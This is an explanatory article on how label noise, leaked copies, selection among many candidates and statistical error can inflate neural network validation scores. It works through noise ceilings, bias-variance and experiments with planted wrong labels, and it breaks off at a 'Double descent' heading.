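# Overfitting to noise as an explanation for suspiciously high validation scores in neural network model selection

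## What a validation score measures and when it looks too good

A validation score is the share of examples held out of training that a model labels correctly. Developers use these scores to choose among models. Suppose a team trains 100 neural networks to name the object in a photograph and scores each on the same 1,000 validation photographs. Ninety-nine score between 88 and 91.5 percent, most of them close to 90, and one scores 93. If that network really is better, the team should use it. If something other than quality raised its score, it may do no better on new photographs than the other 99.

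When a validation score looks too good, people often suspect that the winning network has "overfitted to noise". The phrase is used loosely, but most literally it means that the network has memorized wrong labels in its training data, which normally lowers its score on independent data. Noise can produce a high score only if some further mechanism links it to the validation photographs.

### Three sets of data and many candidates

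A neural network uses many adjustable values, called weights, to predict a label for an input such as the pixels of a photograph. Developers usually divide a collection of examples, each an input with a recorded label, into three parts: a training set, a validation set and a test set. An algorithm adjusts the weights on the training set until the network's predictions match the recorded labels well. Developers then compare the resulting models on the validation set and judge the chosen model once, at the end, on the test set. Any part of the data kept out of training, whether for validation or testing, is called a held-out split.

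Developers also choose hyperparameters, random seeds and checkpoints, which training does not choose for them. Hyperparameters are settings such as the number of layers or the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. A random seed is the number that starts the random-number generator. It determines the initial weights, the order of the examples, random alterations of the inputs, and which parts of the network are switched off by dropout. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) treats these as arbitrary factors in training. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. Each combination of architecture, hyperparameters, seed and checkpoint yields a different model, and each model considered for selection is a candidate. The team with 100 networks may therefore have more candidates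 than it thinks. If it saved 20 checkpoints of each network and kept the one with the best score overall, it chose from 2,000 candidates.

Model selection, the step of picking one candidate, is the reason for keeping a third set. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares it to choosing an archer for a competition by having each one in a group shoot once and taking the one with the best shot. A good archer may have a bad day, and if the group contains many poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by accident and be chosen. The validation score of a network that the team fixes in advance is unbiased, meaning that over many possible validation sets it would average out to the network's true accuracy, but the score of a network picked because of its score tends to be too high. This excess, the selection bias, depends on how many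 candidates the team compared and how much their scores vary. Fresh data that played no part in the choice gives an unbiased estimate.

A set's role depends on how the team uses it, whatever they call it. In another of Seldin's examples, a developer dislikes the test result of one method, tries neural networks instead, and adopts the best of them because its test score is higher. The developer has now used the test set to make a choice, so the score on it is biased too. Adaptive reuse means using earlier scores on a held-out split to decide what to try on it next. The design of public benchmarks encourages this. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a recipe in which competitors may do anything with the training set and are ranked on the test set.

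Overfitting means that a model captures quirks of the data at hand that do not carry over to new data. The word usually refers to the training set. In an extreme case, a nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the most similar training example. It scores 100 percent on the training set almost by definition, because each training example is most similar to itself, so the score does not show how well the classifier handles new inputs. Choosing hyperparameters can also cause overfitting. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) warns that a model can appear to improve merely by adapting too closely to the tuning data. A team that adjusts hyperparameters against the same 1,000 photographs for months may end up with settings that suit only those photographs, even though the training algorithm never used them.

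### Wrong labels

Recorded labels come from people or software, and some are wrong. Frénay and Kabán (2014), in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, trace the errors to inputs that carry too little information, mistakes by experts, tasks on which experts disagree, and slips in communication or encoding. They cite estimates that encoding errors alone affect around five percent of entries in real-world databases.

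With label noise of this kind, clean accuracy, which is agreement with the correct labels, can differ from noisy accuracy, which is agreement with the recorded ones. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) makes the same distinction for errors, using "risk" when the labels are known to be correct and "disagreement rate" when they may not be. A validation score is nearly always a noisy accuracy, since the recorded labels are the only ones the team has. The difference matters most for high scores. If 50 of the 1,000 validation photographs have wrong labels, a network that classifies every object correctly scores 95 percent, and a network that scores 97 percent must have reproduced at least 20 of the wrong labels.

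Whether a network can match wrong labels on photographs outside its training set depends largely on the kind of error. A random label error can't be predicted from the input, as when an annotator means to click "dog" and hits "cat". A systematic label error follows a pattern in the input. For example, annotators who can't tell huskies from wolves may label every husky in the snow a wolf. A network trained on their labels can learn to make the same mistake, and if the same annotators labelled the validation set, each such mistake raises its validation score. Diochnos notes that automated labelling, too, may be both noisy and systematically biased.

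Many real label errors fall between random and systematic. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of X-rays, where blurry images are more likely to be mislabeled than clear ones. Blur then indicates where errors are likely, but not which of the blurry images are mislabeled. In a task with two labels, as long as most blurry images of a given appearance are labeled correctly, predicting the correct label is still the best way to match the recorded labels, even though some of them are wrong. Researchers also use finer categories than random and systematic, but their terms vary. Frénay and Kabán call errors that depend on the input "not at random", while Diochnos calls most of those "at random" and reserves "not at random" for errors that an adversary may choose.

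Memorisation means fitting the label of a particular training example in a way that the rest of the data does not support. The usual measure comes from Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). For a training example with input x and label y, it compares two probabilities, both taken over the randomness of training:

memorisation score = P(model predicts y for x, after training with the example) − P(model predicts y for x, after training without it)

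*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) gives the example of a picture of a cat labeled "chair". If networks trained with this picture call it a chair 98 percent of the time, and networks trained without it do so 1 percent of the time, the score is the difference, 0.97. For an ordinary picture of a cat labeled "cat", the probabilities might be 99 and 98 percent, giving a score of 0.01, because the other cats in the training set are enough for networks to get it right.

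Feldman points out that, by definition, an algorithm that cannot predict a label without observing it must memorise that label to fit it. Random label errors are the clearest case. If a training photograph of a cat is wrongly labelled "chair", memorising that label does not help on an independent validation set, where photographs of similar cats are mostly labelled "cat", and it lowers the score if the network then labels a few of them "chair".

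### How far chance moves a score

Even with perfect labels, a score on 1,000 photographs is an estimate. Suppose a network would be right on a share p of all the photographs that the team could ever collect. Each validation photograph is then like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "correct" with probability p. The result of one toss, counted as 1 or 0, has variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent tosses divides the variance by n, and the square root of that is the standard error, a measure of how far the score typically falls from p:

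standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For p = 0.90 and n = 1,000, this gives √(0.09 / 1,000) = 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points. For n = 10,000 it gives 0.3 points, so using ten times as many photographs reduces the error only about threefold. Since p is unknown, in practice the observed score is used instead. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual 95 percent interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a network that scores 90 percent, the interval is 88.1 to 91.9 percent with 1,000 photographs and 89.4 to 90.6 percent with 10,000.

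The score of 93 percent is a little more than three standard errors above 90 percent. A network with a true accuracy of 90 percent would score 93 percent or higher on 1,000 photographs less than once in a thousand tries. That would be strong evidence that this network's true accuracy is above 90 percent if the team had singled it out beforehand, but the team had 100 candidates, which gave a rare result many more chances to occur.

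The coin-toss model is crude but fits real networks reasonably well. Bouthillier and colleagues repeatedly resampled the data for three classification tasks, retrained, and scored each model on examples left out of its sample. The scores varied by close to the amount the formula predicts. On five tasks, they also varied one source of randomness at a time, with 200 seeds for each. Resampling the data changed the scores most. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance, and repeating the whole hyperparameter search produced about as much, on average, as changing the initial weights. The overall variation was of the same order as individual published improvements on such tasks, so a publishable gain can arise by chance.

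The formula assumes that the examples are independent, and it misleads most easily when they aren't. Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic's language models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The formula gave 0.44 points, but allowing for the shared passages raised the figure to 1.34. The team's photographs could have the same problem. If they came in 100 bursts of ten near-identical shots, and a network got each burst entirely right or entirely wrong, the validation set would hold only 100 independent results. The standard error would then be 3 points, and a score of 93 would be unremarkable.

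The standard 95 percent confidence interval is less reliable on small evaluation sets. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated evaluations with 100 questions and found that this interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. When a model answers every question correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point. They consider the standard interval sound for thousands of examples, but for small sets they recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which does not shrink to a point.

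The difference between two networks' scores includes the uncertainty of both. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference at 90 percent accuracy on 1,000 photographs would be about 1.34 points. Networks that share a validation set tend to fail on the same hard photographs, which makes the standard error smaller. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.95 points, the same as for a single score. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, reanalyses a public ranking of several models and reports that a third of the gaps between neighbours were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

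### What makes a score suspicious

A validation score is suspicious when it is higher than label errors should permit. If 50 of 1,000 validation labels are random errors, the noise ceiling, which is the highest accuracy a model can expect on new data with similarly noisy labels, is 95 percent. A score of 97 percent is well above that and hard to explain by skill. A score far above those of similar models also needs an explanation, and the 93 percent score is an example. The clearest warning is a score that drops on other data. If the winner gets 93 percent on the validation set and 90 percent on an untouched test set, the validation-test gap is 3 points, which is more than chance would usually produce if both sets are large.

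Noise can lead to such scores by three routes:

- **Shared label errors.** The network learns systematic errors from the training labels and gains points by repeating them on validation examples with the same errors.
- **Leaked copies.** Copies of validation examples get into the training set, and the network reproduces their memorised labels, right or wrong.
- **Lucky selection.** The team picks the winner from so many candidates that at least one was likely to do well on that particular split by chance.

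Leakage is any information about held-out examples that reaches training or preprocessing, and copies are only its most obvious form. *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (2019) describes another form that is easy to produce by accident. In cross-validation, developers split the data into several parts and hold out each part in turn. If they keep training the same model instead of training a new one each round, then from the second round on they score it on examples it has already trained on.

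A high score can also have causes other than noise. The network may be good, perhaps because its hyperparameters suit the task. The split may contain unusually few hard photographs, although that would tend to raise the scores of all 100 networks and does not explain why one stands out. Or the scoring code may have a bug, such as dropping the photographs a network fails to process and averaging over the rest. Several causes can also combine. When candidates differ in quality, the best scorer among 100 is likely to be both somewhat better than the average network and somewhat lucky, and separating the two takes evidence beyond the score.

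## When memorised label errors raise a held-out score

Wrong validation labels raise a network's score only if the network gives the same wrong answers, so the increase depends on how well it can predict those errors.

### The ceiling that random errors impose

Suppose a task has K possible labels, and each recorded label is wrong with probability r, whatever the input. A wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other K − 1. A network with clean accuracy A can then match a recorded label in two ways. Either the network and the label are both correct, which has probability (1 − r)A, or both are wrong and happen to agree. The network is wrong with probability 1 − A, and the recorded label then equals its answer with probability r/(K − 1). Adding the two gives:

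noisy accuracy = (1 − r)A + (1 − A) × r / (K − 1)

This is a straight line in A for a given r and K. Toner and Storkey (2024) derive the same relation for error rates in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*. When they trained a network on handwritten digits with 36 percent random label errors, its accuracies on noisy and clean labels stayed almost exactly on the line throughout training.

The line slopes upward as long as r is below (K − 1)/K, which for ten labels means fewer than 90 percent wrong. It then peaks at A = 1, where the second term vanishes and the noisy accuracy equals 1 − r, the noise ceiling. With two labels and r = 0.10, a network that is always right scores 0.90 on average. In a sample of 1,000 photographs, the number of wrong labels will typically differ from 100 by nine or ten, so a perfect network could easily score 91 percent. A score of 95 percent would be more than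 five standard errors above the ceiling.

Random errors also make networks harder to tell apart. In the same example, the slope of the line is 0.8, so a 2-point lead in clean accuracy shrinks to 1.6 points in the validation score. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, derived how many noisy examples are as useful as one perfectly labelled example for judging a classifier. For a network with 90 percent clean accuracy, the formula above implies about 2.6 noisy examples, provided the team knows r. A validation set of 1,000 photographs is then as informative as about 390 perfectly labelled ones.

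### Why memorising random errors lowers the score

Now suppose a network has memorised all its training labels and works like a nearest-neighbour classifier, and that each new photograph shows the same kind of object as its nearest neighbour. With two labels and r = 0.10, the neighbour's label is wrong 10 percent of the time, so the network's clean accuracy is 0.90. It matches the validation label when both labels are right or both are wrong:

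0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

That is 8 points below the score of a network that is always right. The memorised errors raise the score slightly, because two independent errors coincide with probability 0.1², but they lower it far more by contradicting correct labels.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, give a general formula for accuracy measured against noisy labels, (1 − r)² + r²/(K − 1), where r is the fraction of wrong labels and K is the number of possible labels. They argue that a network with enough capacity to fit every training label reproduces the pattern of errors on new data. If 10 percent of the cats in its training set are labelled "dog", it will classify about 10 percent of new cats as dogs, but not the same cats that the validation set mislabels. For ten possible labels and r = 0.10, the formula gives 0.811.

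A network that draws on several training examples at once does better. If it took the majority label of three neighbours, its prediction would be wrong only when at least two of those labels were wrong, which happens 2.8 percent of the time. Its noisy accuracy would be 0.878. Averaging over more neighbours brings the score closer to 0.90, but never above it. A model can therefore become more accurate than the labels it learned from. In *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, Cormack and Kołcz report that the best spam filters make fewer errors than there are in labels from users' feedback, even when the filters learned from the same source of labels.

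### Copies carry the memorised errors across

The calculation changes if some validation photographs are copies of training photographs and carry the same recorded label. The memorising network matches all of these, including the wrong ones. If copies make up a share d of the validation set, the network scores

d + 0.82(1 − d)

With d = 0.10 the score is 0.838, so the copies add 1.8 percentage points. The score passes the ceiling of 0.90 only when d exceeds 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. If half the validation set consists of copies, the network scores 0.91, more than a network that is always right would score, although its clean accuracy is still 0.90.

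Copies can matter well below the 44 percent threshold, which applies to a very crude network competing with a perfect one. A network that memorises its training examples but classifies other photographs with a clean accuracy of 0.98 scores 0.884 where there are no copies, and passes the perfect network's 0.90 once d exceeds 0.14. The threshold also falls when the rival is imperfect. A network with a clean accuracy of 0.95 that has memorised nothing scores 0.86, and even the crude memoriser overtakes it when d exceeds 0.22.

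The copies must share the recorded label as well as the image. If an annotator labelled each copy separately and made independent errors, the memoriser would match those labels only 82 percent of the time, as it does everywhere else.

### Systematic errors reward the wrong answer

Label errors that follow a pattern can raise a validation score even if the validation set contains no copies of training examples. Suppose the annotators who label every husky in the snow a wolf labelled both the training and the validation set, using only "dog" and "wolf". Of the 1,000 validation labels, 100 are wrong: 50 at random, and 50 on snowy huskies. A network that is always right matches 900 labels, while one that has learned to call snowy huskies wolves matches 950, all but the random errors. The second network's clean accuracy is also 0.95, because it is wrong only about the 50 huskies. A team choosing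 by validation score would prefer it to the perfect network because it scores 5 points higher.

The noise ceiling in this example is therefore 0.95, because the r in 1 − r should include only errors that a network cannot predict. A team that counted all 100 wrong labels would put the ceiling at 0.90 and be unable to explain the winner's score. Testing against more accurate labels would expose the problem, but an untouched test set labelled by the same annotators would not, because the network would score about 95 percent there too.

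Learning the husky error isn't memorisation in the strict sense. Many huskies in the training set are labelled as wolves, so the network would call any one of them a wolf even if its photograph were left out.

As with the blurry X-rays, learning a pattern of label errors raises the score only if the wrong label is more common than the correct one. Toner and Storkey call label noise class-preserving if, for every input, the most likely recorded label is also the most likely correct one. If annotators mislabelled 60 percent of snowy huskies as wolves, the noise would no longer be class-preserving. Calling them all wolves would match 30 of the 50 labels instead of 20, which would raise the network's score by 1 point.

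### Estimating the ceiling of a real dataset

To learn how much of a high score is possible without reproducing errors, a team needs an estimate of r, which usually means checking a sample of labels. Santhoshkumar V (2026), in *TamilEOT*, did this for recordings of Tamil telephone calls. The task is to decide from eight seconds of audio whether a speaker has finished or is only pausing. A language model that accepts audio supplied the labels, and a person judged 197 clips without seeing any labels. The estimated accuracy of the labels was 99.3 percent for clips on which separate sources of evidence agreed, and 93.5 percent for disputed clips. These groups make up 62.3 and 37.7 percent of the test set, so the ceiling is

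0.623 × 99.3 + 0.377 × 93.5 = 97.1 percent

Santhoshkumar V concludes that a score much above the ceiling of about 97 percent would mean agreeing with the labeller's errors. The best detector scored 86.13 percent, about 11 points below it. Santhoshkumar V acknowledges that the ceiling is approximate because it rests on one listener, three of whose judgements turned out to be wrong. Even with a perfect listener, a rate of 97 percent measured on 197 clips would have a 95 percent interval of roughly 94 to 99 percent, so a detector scoring 98 percent would not necessarily be suspect.

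The calculation also holds only if label errors are unpredictable. The same language model labelled the training clips, so a detector could learn that model's consistent mistakes and pass 97.1 percent without leakage or luck. Such mistakes can be common. For an earlier set of labels in the project, a simple rule marked speakers as unfinished whenever a pause fell inside a single segment of the transcript, and the listener agreed with only 44.4 percent of those labels. The rule also tended to select longer utterances, so a detector could use length as an audible cue to match the rule's labels, whether or not the speaker had finished.

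If a dataset has many labels for each example, the disagreement among them gives another estimate of the accuracy ceiling. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) developed the method for tasks with two classes. If 40 of 50 people say a picture shows an animal and 10 say an artifact, even the best possible answer disagrees with a randomly chosen person 20 percent of the time. The average of this minority share over all pictures estimates the Bayes error, which is the lowest expected error rate any classifier can achieve. The ceiling is 1 minus the Bayes error.

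Ishida and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, which they regrouped into two classes in four ways. About 50 people had labelled each test picture. A large network, the Vision Transformer, scored above the estimated ceiling in all four versions. The researchers first suspected overfitting to the test set, which contains some copies of training pictures. The network made more errors on a test set without the copies and on a newly collected one, but it still scored above the ceiling on both.

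The network had beaten the ceiling because the two sets of labels were produced differently. CIFAR-10's creators found the pictures by searching for each class name, then shrank them, while the 50 people saw only the shrunken versions and disagreed more often. When Ishida and colleagues scored the network against labels drawn from those 50 people, it no longer beat the ceiling. An estimated ceiling is therefore valid only if the labels used to estimate it come from the same process as those in the held-out split.

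Too few labels per picture lead to the opposite mistake. With one label each, the minority share is always zero and the ceiling appears to be 100 percent. In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) proved that this bias is usually much smaller than earlier theory allowed. For two-class CIFAR-10 with 50 labels per picture, they calculated an upper bound of 0.28 percentage points, compared with 55.7 previously. They suggest that a score near or above the ceiling may indicate that a model has trained on the test set, but the Vision Transformer's result is a reason to check first how the ceiling was estimated.

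### Can a noisy validation set still rank networks?

To choose the best network, a team needs the scores to be in the right order, even if all of them are too low. With uniformly random errors the order is right on average, because the line relating noisy to clean accuracy slopes upward. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved a more general result under three assumptions:

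- The recorded label depends only on the correct label and not on anything else about the input.
- For each correct label, annotators record that label more often than any other single label.
- The classifiers under consideration include one that is right on practically every input.

The perfect classifier then has the highest noisy accuracy, 1 − ε, where ε is the overall share of wrong labels. For inputs whose correct label is i, let T(i, j) be the probability that annotators record label j, and C(i, j) the probability that the classifier answers j. The classifier's noisy accuracy on these inputs is the sum of T(i, j) × C(i, j) over all j. Since the C values add up to 1, this sum is a weighted average of the T values, and it is largest when all the weight falls on the largest T value. By the second assumption, that value is T(i, i), so the best classifier always gives the correct answer.

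The theorem also limits how bad a classifier near the ceiling can be:

clean error ≤ (ceiling − noisy accuracy) / smallest difference T(i, i) − T(i, j)

With two labels and 10 percent random errors, the smallest difference between the probabilities of the correct and incorrect labels is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so a classifier 4 points below the ceiling has a clean error of at most 0.04 / 0.8 = 5 percent. If annotators confuse one label with another 42 percent of the time, the difference falls to 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16 and the limit rises to 25 percent, which is too loose to be very useful.

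The assumption that a perfect classifier is available matters most in practice, because the candidates in a real selection are all imperfect and the theorem does not guarantee that noisy labels will rank them correctly. Suppose half the photographs show cats and half show dogs, and annotators record 30 percent of the cats as dogs but never mislabel a dog. One network mistakes 10 percent of cats for dogs and makes no other errors, so its clean accuracy is 95 percent. Another mistakes 6 percent of dogs for cats and makes no other errors, so its clean accuracy is 97 percent. On the recorded labels, the first network scores 83 percent and the second 82, because many cats are labelled as dogs and mistaking a cat for a dog therefore lowers the score less than mistaking a dog for a cat.

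Toner and Storkey proved that choosing the candidate with the highest accuracy on noisy labels is guaranteed to find the best one, for any candidates and data, only if the label errors are uniformly random and preserve the most likely label. In one of their examples, with 42 percent of labels switched between pairs of classes, the decision tree with the highest noisy accuracy was 18 points less accurate on clean labels than the best tree. Noisy accuracy worked much better for neural networks in their experiments with planted errors. Stopping training by noisy validation accuracy matched or beat stopping by clean accuracy in 93 percent of settings, though they counted overlapping ranges of results from three runs as a match.

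A finite validation set adds chance error. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a classifier is chosen in advance and scored on 1,000 noisy examples, there is at most a 1 percent chance that the score exceeds its true accuracy on noisy labels by more than 4.8 points. They also compared clean and noisy validation on Clothing1M, a dataset of a million pictures of clothes with naturally occurring label errors. They used 14,000 validation examples of either kind to choose among stages of an ordinary training run. Networks chosen with clean labels reached 69.0 percent test accuracy, and those chosen with noisy labels reached 69.1 percent. This was a fairly easy test of the method, since taking the last stage gave about 68 percent.

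Label errors that depend on the input can reverse the ranking of two models. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, trained two classifiers on CIFAR-10 pictures with such errors in 40 percent of the training and validation labels. The first was pretrained on unlabelled pictures. The second was trained by co-teaching, in which two networks train together and each picks out examples for the other that are probably labelled correctly. The first scored higher on the noisy validation labels, 46.5 percent to 45.9, but lower on the correct labels, 65.8 percent to 69.9, so selection by validation score would have picked the worse classifier.

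A margin of 0.6 points could easily be chance on a few thousand pictures. It is harder to explain by chance why the better classifier didn't lead. If the errors had been uniformly random, the formula at the start of this section would give noisy accuracies of about 41.0 percent for the worse classifier and 43.3 percent for the better one. They scored 5.5 and 2.6 points higher than that. They may have learned some of the wrong labels, or the errors may have fallen mostly on pictures they would have got wrong anyway. Either would raise a noisy score without raising clean accuracy, and the worse classifier benefited more.

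Evidence from medicine comes from Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, who tested ten methods for handling label noise, along with ordinary training, on seven sets of medical images. For each training run they reported the test accuracy of three choices: the checkpoint with the highest noisy validation accuracy, the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy, and the average of the last few checkpoints. The results for ordinary training show how much the benefit of noisy validation varied:

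| Images and label errors | Best on test set | Chosen by noisy validation | Last checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, 20% planted errors that depend on the image | 94.7% | 94.5% | 93.3% |
| Tissue slides, 50% planted random errors | 93.8% | 93.0% | 52.3% |
| Retinas, labels from community health workers | 61.5% | 59.4% | 46.4% |
| Chest X-rays, labels extracted from reports | 43.1% | 34.3% | 37.1% |

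On the tissue slides, choosing by noisy validation accuracy avoided a collapse of about 40 points late in training. On the chest X-rays, it was worse than taking the last checkpoints, both for ordinary training and for three of the ten special methods. On the retinal images, ordinary training lost only 2 points compared with the best checkpoint, but two of the special methods lost more than 11. When the researchers planted errors in 90 percent of the labels, nothing worked well, and choosing by noisy validation accuracy often gave worse checkpoints than the last ones.

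The gap between the first two columns overstates the harm from noisy labels, because Ma and colleagues picked the best checkpoint by its test score, which makes that score partly luck. The retinal validation set has only 400 images, which gives a standard error of about 2.5 points at 60 percent accuracy, so even perfect labels would sometimes have led to a poor choice. Without a comparison that used clean validation labels, the benchmark cannot separate the effect of label errors from that of a small validation set.

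## The bias-variance view and experiments with planted wrong labels

A nearest-neighbour classifier loses accuracy because each prediction copies a single training label, including any error in it. The bias-variance decomposition describes this kind of loss for models in general. It splits a model's expected error into three terms, one of which, the variance, measures how much the predictions depend on the particular training set. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat applied it to neural networks in 1992. These terms describe the model's predictions, not the validation score, which has its own bias and variance.

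### The three terms

The decomposition is simplest when labels are numbers and the error is the squared difference between label and prediction. Let f(x) be the average recorded label for examples with input x. A single recorded label y is then f(x) + ε, where ε is a random error with mean zero and variance s². A model's prediction g(x) depends on the training set it happened to get. If a team could draw many training sets and train a model on each, the predictions for x would have some average m(x). The difference between label and prediction on a new example has three parts:

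y − g(x) = ε + [f(x) − m(x)] + [m(x) − g(x)]

Now square this and average over training sets and new labels. The products of different parts average to zero, because the new error ε has nothing to do with the training set and because g(x) averages to m(x). That leaves

expected squared error = s² + [f(x) − m(x)]² + variance of g(x)

The first term is irreducible noise, which no model can predict. It sets a minimum for squared error, much as the noise ceiling sets a maximum for accuracy. The second is the squared bias, the further error that would remain even if the team averaged the predictions from all those training sets. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship has a large bias. The third term, the variance, measures how much the prediction changes from one training set to another. Random errors in the training labels increase the variance, because a different training set would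 contain different errors.

### Why fitted noise widens the gap

In k-nearest-neighbour regression, the prediction for x is the average label of the k most similar training examples. Each of those labels contains its own random error with variance s², and the average of k independent errors has variance s²/k. For given training inputs, the formula becomes

expected squared error = s² + [f(x) − average of f over the k neighbours]² + s²/k

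A small k makes the model flexible. The neighbours lie close to x, so the bias is small, but averaging so few labels does little to reduce the effect of their errors. These errors add s² to the variance of the prediction when k = 1 and a tenth of that when k = 10. With k = 10, however, some of the neighbours may be too far away to resemble x, which raises the bias.

The same calculation gives the error on the training set. Every training example is its own nearest neighbour, so its prediction includes 1/k of its own label error. If f hardly changes among the neighbours, the expected squared errors are:

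- training examples: s²(1 − 1/k)
- new examples: s²(1 + 1/k)

The gap between the training error and the held-out error is 2s²/k. Half of it comes from the training error being too low and half from the held-out error being higher than necessary. With k = 1, the training error is zero and the held-out error is 2s². For labels of 0 and 1 with 10 percent random errors, s² is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the held-out error is 0.18. This matches the memorising network of the previous section, which agreed with 82 percent of the validation labels.

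The bias-variance view therefore predicts that fitting noise will widen the gap between training and held-out scores, which developers look for in learning curves. It does not by itself predict a high held-out score. Fitted noise lowers the error on a validation example only if that example behaves like a training example, as a leaked copy with the same recorded label does. The expected error on such an example is s²(1 − 1/k) instead of s²(1 + 1/k).

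For accuracy, the three terms no longer simply add up, and variance lowers accuracy only when it changes the predicted label. For both kinds of error, researchers still expected bias to fall and variance to rise as models became more flexible, so that held-out error would first fall and then rise in a U shape. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports that Geman and colleagues did find that variance rose with the width of their networks. By the 2010s, successful networks had more weights than training examples, and on the classical view they should have overfitted badly.

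### Networks that fit random labels

How much noise such networks could fit became clear in a well-known experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks without changing the settings. A small version of the Inception network, with 1.65 million weights, gave these results without data augmentation or weight decay, two common methods for limiting overfitting:

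| Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

With ten classes, guessing would achieve about the same 9.78 percent. Other networks performed similarly, and training on random labels took at most a few times longer. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2 percent of the random labels. It still fitted about 90 percent with methods for limiting overfitting turned on.

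Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d input values each. For the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, each with 3,072 values, that is about 103,000 weights, far fewer than the Inception network had.

The result was a problem for theories that attributed good test scores to the models' simplicity. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why. If the networks were effectively simple, training and test error should be close. Random labels make a high test error unavoidable, so the training error should have been high too, but it was close to zero. A perfect training score therefore doesn't show that the labels contain anything to learn.

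The test scores, however, fell to chance when the labels were random. When only some labels were random, test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels, even though the networks fitted all of them. The capacity to memorise noise did not produce a high score on independent data at any level of corruption.

### Patterns first, wrong labels later

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, examined when memorisation happens during training. They assigned random labels to between 20 and 80 percent of the examples in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Validation accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, then declined as they fitted the random ones.

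In another experiment, they trained 100 networks for one pass through the training set, each with different starting weights and a different data order. With real data, many examples were classified correctly by nearly all the networks or by almost none, so some were clearly easier than others. When random noise replaced the images, the examples differed no more than they would by chance. The networks had evidently learned patterns that many real examples share.

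A survey, *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), gives the usual explanation for why networks learn general patterns before they fit wrong labels. Training changes the weights to reduce the error on each batch of examples. Correctly labelled pictures of cats mostly push the weights the same way, while mislabelled examples push them in inconsistent directions that largely cancel. Once the network gets the ordinary examples right, most of the remaining error comes from the mislabelled ones, and further training fits those.

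More recent runs show how large the effect can be. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a small network on MNIST for 200 epochs, changing a fixed share of the training labels to random wrong digits. The test accuracies below are clean accuracies, averaged over ten runs:

| Wrong training labels | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best | Final test accuracy | Wrong labels memorised by the end |
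|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 109 | 98.5% | – |
| 20% | 97.3% | 6 | 85.5% | 97.9% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 5 | 65.9% | 98.0% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4 | 43.0% | 97.4% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3 | 20.0% | 96.2% |

With 20 percent of the training labels wrong, the network at epoch 5 still classified 96.3 percent of the mislabelled training digits correctly. It learned to reproduce the wrong labels later in training.

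A team with only noisy labels would see the same decline. Training accuracy, measured against the recorded labels, rose from 79.0 percent at epoch 5 to 99.2 percent at the end. If the validation labels contained the same kind of errors, the formula relating clean to noisy accuracy gives validation scores of 77.9 percent at the best epoch and 68.7 percent at the end. The gap between training and validation accuracy would then grow from about 1 point to 30, partly because the validation score falls.

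This decline makes noisy validation useful for choosing a checkpoint. Baygorrea and Gomes picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on 1,000 held-out digits with freshly drawn label errors. Its clean accuracy was on average at most 0.4 points below the best checkpoint's with up to 60 percent wrong labels, and 2 points below with 80 percent. Taking the last checkpoint lowered clean accuracy by 12 to 66 points.

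There is also evidence that accurate networks are slower to fit wrong labels. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022) compared two copies of the same architecture, one trained on correct CIFAR-10 labels and one trained with half the labels noisy. Their test accuracies were 95.4 and 58.4 percent. They then trained each network on a single picture of a deer labelled "cat". The less accurate network fitted the wrong label after 2 steps and the more accurate one after 99. The networks had learned from different labels, so this does not prove that accuracy itself causes the difference. But among many networks trained on the same half-noisy labels, those that fitted more of the wrong labels tended to be less accurate on correctly labelled test data. A high score on such data is therefore some evidence against heavy memorisation of wrong labels.

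### Double descent

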